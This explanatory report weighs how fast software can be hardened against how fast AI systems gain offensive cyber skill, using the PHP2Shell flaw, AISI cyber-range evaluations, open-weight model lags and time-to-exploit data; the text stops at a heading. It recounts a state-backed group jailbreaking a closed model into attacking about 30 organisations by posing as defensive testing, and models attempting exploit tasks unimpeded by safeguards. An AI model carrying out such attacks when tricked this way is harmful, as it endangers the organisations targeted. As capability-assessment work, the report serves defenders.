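# Forecasting whether software hardening can outpace AI offensive cyber capability

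## The two timelines being compared

Software hardening means making programs, and the machines that run them, harder to break into. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break in. Attackers and defenders both work with vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what its owner did not permit. Attackers develop exploits, meaning working code or procedures that use a flaw to gain access or cause harm, while defenders write patches, which change the software to remove the flaw. Until recently, both jobs needed scarce human experts. AI systems can now do much of either job, so it matters a great deal which one they speed up more.

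An exploit works as soon as it exists, but a patch protects only the systems where someone has installed it. Defenders have more steps to complete, and an AI system that shortens one of them may barely change the total time.

### One flaw, from mistake to patch

Most vulnerabilities have poorly documented histories. One exception is a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites. In October 2026, PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for this flaw and a closely related one, together known as PHP2Shell.

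OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a field report from a firm that runs decoy servers, lists PHP versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected, so the flaw dates back to 2012, when 5.4.0 was released. PHP's developers saw the first signs of it only in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed them while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could yet show how to attack the flaw. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not choose between them. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that funds PHP's development, calls the delay a structural failure.

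On 11 August 2026, Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, ended the stalemate by reporting that the flaw allowed remote code execution (RCE), meaning a stranger could run programs on someone else's server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz submitted further ways to attack it on 24 August. Since several teams reached the same flaw within two weeks, an attacker could plausibly have done so too.

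Verifying a vulnerability report takes time, even when the report is rejected. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

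Writing the fix then took several people working full time until October. Meanwhile, the finders withheld details under coordinated disclosure. In this practice, finders report a flaw privately to the maintainer and delay publication, commonly for 90 days, so that a patch is ready when the public, including attackers, learns of the flaw. PHP released its fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

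Installing the patch was the last step. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived. Many had no official package to install, because the PHP project supports only versions from 8.2 onward. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (15%) on versions past the end of support. This figure is a minimum because it counts only servers that reveal an outdated version. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

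### Where attackers can enter

Attackers had three ways into this story, and each opened at a different date.

Attackers could have found the flaw themselves at any time since 2012. A flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available is called a zero-day. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, uses the term more broadly for any flaw without a released patch, and calls it an N-day once a patch is released. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before their disclosure, according to Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). AI has begun to help attackers with zero-days too. In May 2026 Google reported, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker had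 planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

Attackers can also learn of a flaw from a leak. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, screenshots and identification numbers for the PHP flaws began to circulate. Daubois, in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026), judged that the rumors had the severity right but most of the details wrong. Even inaccurate rumors may be enough to help an attacker find a flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relayed an account from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who said his AI agents used a rough idea of what another flaw concerned to find it well before the patch was public. Coordinated disclosure depends on hints being nearly useless to outsiders. If AI agents can turn a hint into an exploit, it becomes much harder for dozens of companies to keep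 a flaw secret for ten weeks.

The patch itself gives attackers a third chance, because anyone can compare the software before and after the change to locate the flaw. The PHP Foundation complained that one distributor, Chainguard, shipped the fix early, on 21 October, letting attackers study it while everyone else was still waiting. Studying a patch this way once took skilled people days or weeks. In November 2026, Google described an AI framework that turned patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026).

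Accounts of what followed the PHP release differ, partly because people count different things. Poireault wrote on 22 October that analysts saw large-scale exploitation. OffSeq's decoys logged attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours, and no attempt against those decoys could have succeeded. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Two days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. By December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the response had been an overreaction. The record can't show whether it was, because a month with few attacks could mean either that the flaw was hard to exploit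 or that the emergency patching worked.

### The window of vulnerability

The standard account of this sequence, *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), gives a vulnerability seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone automates the attack so that unskilled people can use it) and death (when too few exploitable systems remain to matter). The middle states can come in almost any order. A computer moves between hardened, vulnerable and compromised states. It is hardened when it has every security correction installed, and becomes vulnerable again whenever one comes out that it lacks. The window of vulnerability is the period in which attackers can exploit a flaw that is not yet fixed on a given system. Owners install patches at different times, so the window closes on different dates for different machines.

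The researchers expected break-ins to rise after a flaw was discovered and fall once a patch appeared. To test this, they used incident reports from 1996 to 1999 at the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearinghouse for such reports. They picked the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents, read the case summaries, and counted only confirmed intrusions.

The researchers found a different pattern in all three cases, with a patch available at least a month before victims reported intrusions. The discoverer of a flaw in phf, a directory program that came with popular web servers, published it on 5 February 1996, and instructions for correcting it followed within weeks. A script to exploit it appeared in June, and intrusions took off in August and continued until November 1998. A flaw in a mail server became public together with its fix in March 1997, a script followed two months later, and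 break-ins continued for more than a year. BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, did best because its operators paid attention, but the intrusions still lasted six months. The researchers concluded that installing the patches promptly would have prevented almost all the intrusions, and that automation of the attack, more than disclosure, set off the wave of break-ins.

A companion paper, *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000), fitted one curve to all three cases, in which the cumulative number of reported incidents grows roughly with the square root of time. The elapsed time must therefore quadruple for the count to double. New break-ins become rarer but continue for a very long time.

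This result may not generalize far, because victims chose whether to report, and a method that selects the flaws with the most incidents will miss the ones that spies use quietly. The authors granted that better patching would stop mostly nuisance attacks by amateurs. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) brings together later measurements. Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used for 312 days on average before disclosure, after which the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, and 97 of them were zero-days. These findings are compatible, since the first attack on a flaw now often precedes the fix, but most break-ins may still happen afterwards.

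Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to determine from public records the order in which vulnerabilities were reported, patched and exploited, but the evidence was thin. They examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of use in real attacks, many from catalogs of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Only 15.7% had a dated patch, and none had a date for the report to the vendor. Where the order was clear, the patch came first in 307 cases and exploitation came first in 59, by a median of 7.6 days. But most of the exploitation dates record when a catalog listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack, so the figure of 307 overstates how often patches preceded attacks.

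The older finding also depended on the delay between a fix and the first script. In the 1990s cases this delay was usually about two to four months, though it was six days for a second flaw in the mail server. An owner who installed patches monthly would normally have been fine. How much of that delay remains depends on the time to exploit, which is the interval from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first. Charrier and Weiner put the average for 2023 at five days.

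### The condition for safety

A machine is safe from a particular flaw if defenders find the flaw, fix it and install the fix on that machine before any attacker finds the flaw and builds a working exploit. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) splits the defenders' time into three intervals: from discovering the flaw to announcing it, writing the patch, and patching deployed systems. The total must be shorter than the time attackers take to find the flaw and build an exploit, with both measured from the same starting point.

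Once a patch is released, attackers can use it to locate the flaw, so what matters is whether owners install the patch before attackers build an exploit. If AI finds and fixes a flaw that no attacker would have discovered for another five years, owners who update within hours are better off, but those who update once a year are worse off for most of that year.

The comparison depends on the number of flaws as well as the speed of each fix. Remediation throughput is the number of confirmed flaws for which people can write, release and install fixes per unit of time, and the backlog is the number of known flaws not yet fixed. A team that can fix any single flaw in a week can still fall behind if AI finds ten a day, which is why some models of the contest use ideas from queueing theory.

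### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about AI and cybersecurity are often answering different questions. One is whether AI favors offense or defense in the long run, once both sides have strong tools and old code has been inspected. Another is how long any dangerous period before that will last. This depends on how quickly each side improves and on the head start, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. The release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control, ends the head start for any capability the model has. A third question is which systems will remain vulnerable after most others have been hardened.

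The PHP case is encouraging about the long run. Auditors with AI tools exposed the danger of a flaw that had been in the code for about 14 years, and current versions have a fix. The transition looks worse, because the embargo was broken, someone tried to exploit the flaw before it was fixed, and there was a rush to update. Neither observation helps much with servers on unsupported versions, because nobody is maintaining them. The same goes for much operational technology, the computers that control pumps, turbines and production lines, where an update may mean stopping the plant. Someone can therefore be optimistic about the long run and still expect several bad years, with some machines open to attack for as long as they run.

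### Three kinds of hardening

Patching removes one flaw at a time. It is the quickest remedy and the easiest to check, but it does nothing about other flaws and sometimes does not fully fix the one it targets. About four weeks after the October release, PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities. One of them resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

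A more ambitious approach removes whole classes of flaw. The mail server and BIND flaws of the 1990s were both buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allotted to its data. The two PHP flaws of October 2026 were also memory errors. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, rules out common errors of this kind, so code rewritten in one would probably have had none of the four. It would not have prevented the flaw in phf, whose programmers forgot to filter out one character that let visitors insert their own commands. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that code meets a written specification, can rule out mistakes like that if the specification covers them. Arbaugh and his colleagues already thought that preventing flaws at the design stage offered the best long-term hope, with diligent patching in the meantime.

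Isolation accepts that some attacks will succeed and limits what they achieve. The phf program usually ran with the highest privileges on its machine, so one bad character could give an attacker full control. An attacker who uses the PHP flaw gets only the web server's rights, so the damage depends on what the owner has let the server access. The most extreme form of isolation is to take systems offline, as companies and governments did with hundreds of websites on 21 October. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Coker (2026) reports the view of Symantec's Dick O'Brien that organizations should now assume exploitation and plan around it. Symantec sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Still, isolation is the only kind of hardening that an owner can apply against a flaw nobody has found yet, or on a machine that will never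 get another patch.

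## How fast AI attack capability grows and spreads

How long defenders have depends on how quickly AI gets better at attacking, and on how soon that ability reaches people who would misuse it. Researchers have tried to measure both in months.

### Measuring attack skill in human hours

The usual measure of AI attack capability is the cyber time horizon, the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research nonprofit, developed the method for software engineering. To apply it to hacking, testers time security experts on a set of tasks, then run a model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds. Models mostly do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so a curve fitted to success rate against task length slopes downward. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

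In its simplest form the curve is logistic. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a human, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives h / 4^(1/b), so with *b* = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The same model could have a horizon of four hours or one hour depending on the threshold, and a figure without its threshold means very little.

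*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the fullest account of the method in practice. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, for example by working out what a program does without its source code. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates. Each model may use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. With that limit, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

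The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that take people hours. A three-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an expert for three hours. The measure is more useful for tracking change, because testing this year's and last year's models on the same tasks can show how much they have improved.

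### Doubling times

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gave an early estimate of how fast AI hacking capability is growing, though Peters described it as a rough note written mainly to learn. Peters tested several years of models on five benchmarks, with tasks estimated to take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time doubled about every five months, reaching six minutes by mid-2025. Each model got only one attempt, which Peters acknowledged as a limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

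Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, reached about three hours at the 50% success threshold with two million tokens.

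In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. In February 2026, it revised the estimate at the 80% threshold to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared. Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

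AISI seems not to have published a new doubling time since the 4.7-month figure, because its tests are too easy for the newest models. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once testers lifted the token limit. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% requires some failures, and the newest models hardly fail, so AISI is building harder tests.

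The trend before Mythos Preview looks fairly solid. Dropping any single model from that data leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's separate data on software engineering. The two sets of tasks need overlapping skills, so this result partly confirms the trend.

The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. The studies used different tasks and rules, so Peters's six minutes from June 2025 and Lyptus's three hours from February 2026 can't be compared directly. Treating them as points on one line would imply that the horizon doubled every seven weeks, far faster than either study found.

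Measured capability also depends on the token budget. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the growth rate Lyptus estimates. Attackers can use more tokens than testers allow. AISI acknowledges that its token cap understates what models can do, and adds that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed cap may also hide some of the growth.

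### What the rates imply a year ahead

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. The table starts from Lyptus's three-hour horizon of February 2026 and applies three of the published rates.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times | 8.5 hours | 30 months |
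| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 4.3 times | 12.9 hours | 21 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times | 17.6 hours | 18 months |

The forecast from the fastest rate is about twice the forecast from the slowest after one year, about four times after two years and about nine times after three. For a plan that covers the next year, the choice of rate matters less than the token budget did in Lyptus's test. In every row of the table, a model completes a full working day's task about half the time by February 2027. The choice of rate matters more than any other factor if the plan covers three years.

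The table imperfectly applies AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, measured at 80% success, to a horizon measured at 50%. Its projected growth may also have been too slow from the start, because Mythos Preview was solving AISI's 8- to 12-hour tasks without fail within about two months of the table's starting date.

Growth could slow down as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied software tasks and assumed that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assumed that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute themselves. From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and the compute spent on research and training grew at steady exponential rates. Under these assumptions the two growth rates must be proportional:

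growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, and a doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 9.4. As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only compute changes. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with some flattening at the top.

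Using OpenAI's own spending projections delays the model's forecast for when AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. But those projections show compute growth slowing only from about 2028, so the slowdown barely affects a 12-month forecast. The model also assumes that only compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems can speed up research on algorithms, the delay will be shorter.

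### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into an organization requires completing many such tasks in sequence and recovering when one fails. Testers measure this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On AISI's range "The Last Ones", a model that already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours.

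*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 report from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency. According to the report, the best public models went in 18 months from almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. No model finished the attack until Mythos Preview did in April. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

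Both of those ranges were weakly defended, and their designers had planted a route for models to find. AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant a route. The NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on each computer. A model started with a network connection and no credentials, and had to take administrative control of the research domain.

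AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer. The models devised their own experiments and built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

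Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, draws on AISI's technical report to list several conditions that made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company. Testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines lacked recent patches, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first.

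The largest omission is that Zero Energy had no security team and no person or AI responding to alerts. The NCSC had noted in March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed on a monitored network. The range can't show whether a competent team would have caught the intruder in time.

Other omissions probably made the simulation harder than a real attack. The simulated network was new and had none of the forgotten servers and careless users that help real attackers. It also ran entirely on local machines, while most organizations depend on cloud services, so the result may overstate or understate what the models could do against them. In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI exploits existing gaps and does not yet create access where basic security is sound. Zero Energy casts doubt on that, although an accidental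 gap helped the models.

Results were more mixed in tests on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark that uses real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on challenges rated easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

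OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, its highest rating for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either build working zero-day exploits of every severity, unaided, for many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second capability, and AISI said its results supported the rating. The unsolved Elite challenges suggest that the first capability remained harder, at least for GPT-6 Astra.

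### How far behind open-weight models are

All the models that have led these tests are closed, so people can use them only through their developers, who can monitor use and ban accounts. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose users can also remove its safeguards and whose developer can't recall it after release.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by matching each open-weight model to earlier closed models with similar performance. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from novice to expert level. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed like the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. For open-weight models released from January to September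 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The ranges are weaker evidence than the tasks because there are only a few. They may still be more relevant, since a model that stalls halfway through a network hasn't completed an attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag could be a little shorter. A full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which did worse on the range.

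The Beijing company Moonshot AI followed a month later with Kimi K3. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven in ten. Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it only three months before Kimi K3 did.

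Kimi K3 did worse than the best closed models at writing exploits. The evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scored how far each model got toward a complete exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The evaluators called the assessment preliminary, and they based Kimi K3's overall capability score on this benchmark alone. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

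Newer figures don't show the gap between open-weight and closed models closing further. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of cyber ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the result on 23 October, so the closed models it matched date from around late March or April. Earlier in the year, Lyptus had found a lag of 5.7 months. These estimates come from different methods and mostly overlap, so about half a year is a fair summary. There is little sign of a trend since AISI's mid-2026 measurement.

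The gap in ability that a given lag produces depends on how fast capability grows. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the frontier's. If growth speeds up and the lag stays the same, open-weight models fall further behind in ability, but defenders gain no extra time.

### From the lag to the head start

Defenders' head start is *a* − *d*, where *d* is the month they start using a capability and *a* is the month attackers get an equivalent one. AISI treats the open-weight lag as a window in which defenders can prepare. The head start equals this lag if defenders start using the best closed model on the day it comes out and attackers have to wait for an open-weight model that matches it.

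Some attackers use closed models instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked its closed model into attacking about 30 organizations by presenting the work as defensive testing. Defenders had close to no head start on that group. Attackers may also not need a model as capable as the best closed ones, because many useful attacks are easier than the hardest benchmark tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

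The lag also overstates defenders' head start when they begin late or lose access to a model. Most organizations don't start scanning their code on the day a model launches. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and governments in allied countries losing access without warning. The shutdown didn't delay open-weight developers.

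The lag understates the head start when developers give selected defenders a model before its public release, because *d* then comes before the lag starts. Attackers can also be slow to put a model to use. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and running it takes expensive hardware and some skill. An average lag across many tasks is probably too short for the hardest work, such as complete browser exploits, on which Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41.

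The lag also allows a rough estimate of when open-weight models will have the abilities seen on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an equivalent open-weight model between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The date could be somewhat earlier, because GPT-6 Astra also solved the range and was already on Epoch's index in October. It could be later if this jump is harder to copy than earlier ones. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

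A four-month head start leaves little time to fix software flaws and install the patches. The PHP developers took 71 days to get from a confirmed report to a released fix. If a team found a similar flaw on the first day of that head start and worked at the same pace, system owners would have about seven weeks to install the patch.

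## How quickly disclosed flaws become attacks

Once a flaw is public, system owners have only as long to fix it as attackers need to build an exploit. Published measurements of that time seem to contradict each other. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, puts the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018–19 and minus seven days in 2025, meaning the average first attack came a week before the patch. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. But the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication also fell over the same period, from 28.9% to 23.4%.

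### Two ways to time an attack

Mandiant measures from the release of the patch to the first known attack and averages the results, so every zero-day adds a negative number. Let *z* be the share of zero-days, *E* the average number of days by which attackers beat the patch on those flaws, and *L* the average delay after the patch for all the others. Then

mean = (1 − z) × L − z × E

In Mandiant's data for 2023, about 70% of the exploited flaws were zero-days. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploited zero-days 20 days before the patch and other flaws 23 days after it. The mean time from patch to exploitation would be about minus seven days. If only 40% of the flaws were zero-days, it would be about plus six. A larger share of zero-days can therefore lower the mean by 13 days without any attacker getting faster. A single flaw that spies had used for two years before anyone noticed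 would also lower the mean of 100 flaws by about seven days, unless the analyst removed it as an outlier.

Mandiant's 2023 count also covered only flaws disclosed that year. This lowers the average because it leaves out older flaws that attackers first used long after the patch. A mean of minus seven days suggests that attackers often exploit flaws before vendors patch them, but an owner can't use it to decide how long a new patch can wait.

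VulnCheck measures the time from when a flaw gets a public record in the CVE list, the shared catalog that numbers known vulnerabilities, to the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers all 495 flaws, whatever their age, that VulnCheck added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median is the middle value of these times, so it depends on how many of the flaws were zero-days but not on how early the attacks on them began.

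The full version of the review, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), sorts these flaws by the time from publication to the first evidence of an attack. The column for the earlier period is unlabeled, but its share of attacks on or before publication matches the 2025 figure.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
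| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median fell because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total, even though attackers used a smaller share of flaws before publication. The share they had used by the end of the first month rose only from 38% to 39%, but within that group some attacks shifted from before publication to the weeks just after it.

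That result could have occurred even if attackers had not sped up, because the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the next. With many more new flaws to choose from, more of the flaws attackers exploit will be new.

Although the median is 80 days, owners had no time to respond to nearly a quarter of the flaws and only hours to respond to some others. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, a programming tool, after 9 hours and 41 minutes.

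### The case against a surge

AI tools are finding far more flaws than people used to, but Garrity looked for a surge in attacks and didn't find one. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. (The earlier figures appear to cover half-years too, since the table lists 336 such flaws for all of 2025.) VulnCheck added only 10% more flaws to its catalog of exploited flaws than in the previous half-year, even though the number of published flaws rose 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws dropped to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

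Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Attackers had used one of 126 published flaws found by Project Glasswing, Anthropic's bug-finding program. Garrity concludes that the danger is real but overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

Garrity treats the 1.3% and the 1.4% as roughly equal and infers that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to attract attackers, but the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% divides exploited flaws of any age by flaws published in the same half-year, so it isn't the chance that a new flaw gets exploited. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 published flaws, of which 200 early attacks would be about 0.6%. By that standard, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as others. The comparison is loose, because 14 is a small number and some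 of the AI-found flaws had presumably been public for longer than a month, but it weakens the claim that the two rates match.

Attackers may prefer flaws found with AI because a larger share of them allow remote code execution. Google's researchers found that half do, compared with 26% of other flaws (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). They think this is mostly because research teams often point their AI tools at infrastructure and at the barriers that protect sensitive access.

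Late detection is the biggest weakness in the case against a surge. In the 2025 column of the table, 62% of the flaws had their first evidence of exploitation more than a month after publication. If flaws from early 2026 follow the same pattern, the 200 known cases will grow to about 500. Investigators also sometimes discover months later that attackers had used a flaw in its first week. Unlike the counts for 2024 and 2025, the 2026 count hasn't had time to include such discoveries, so the counts could look flat even if the true number has risen.

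Detection is uneven as well as late. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's half-year data were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Several security companies watch WordPress closely, and one, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495 flaws. Routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network get much less scrutiny. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and consider that an underestimate, because most of the devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder.

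Finally, these statistics count flaws rather than victims. A flaw that attackers tried once and a flaw that let them into 400 organizations each add one to the total. If AI mainly helps attackers use each flaw against more targets, the number of exploited flaws could stay flat while the damage grows.

### Google's count

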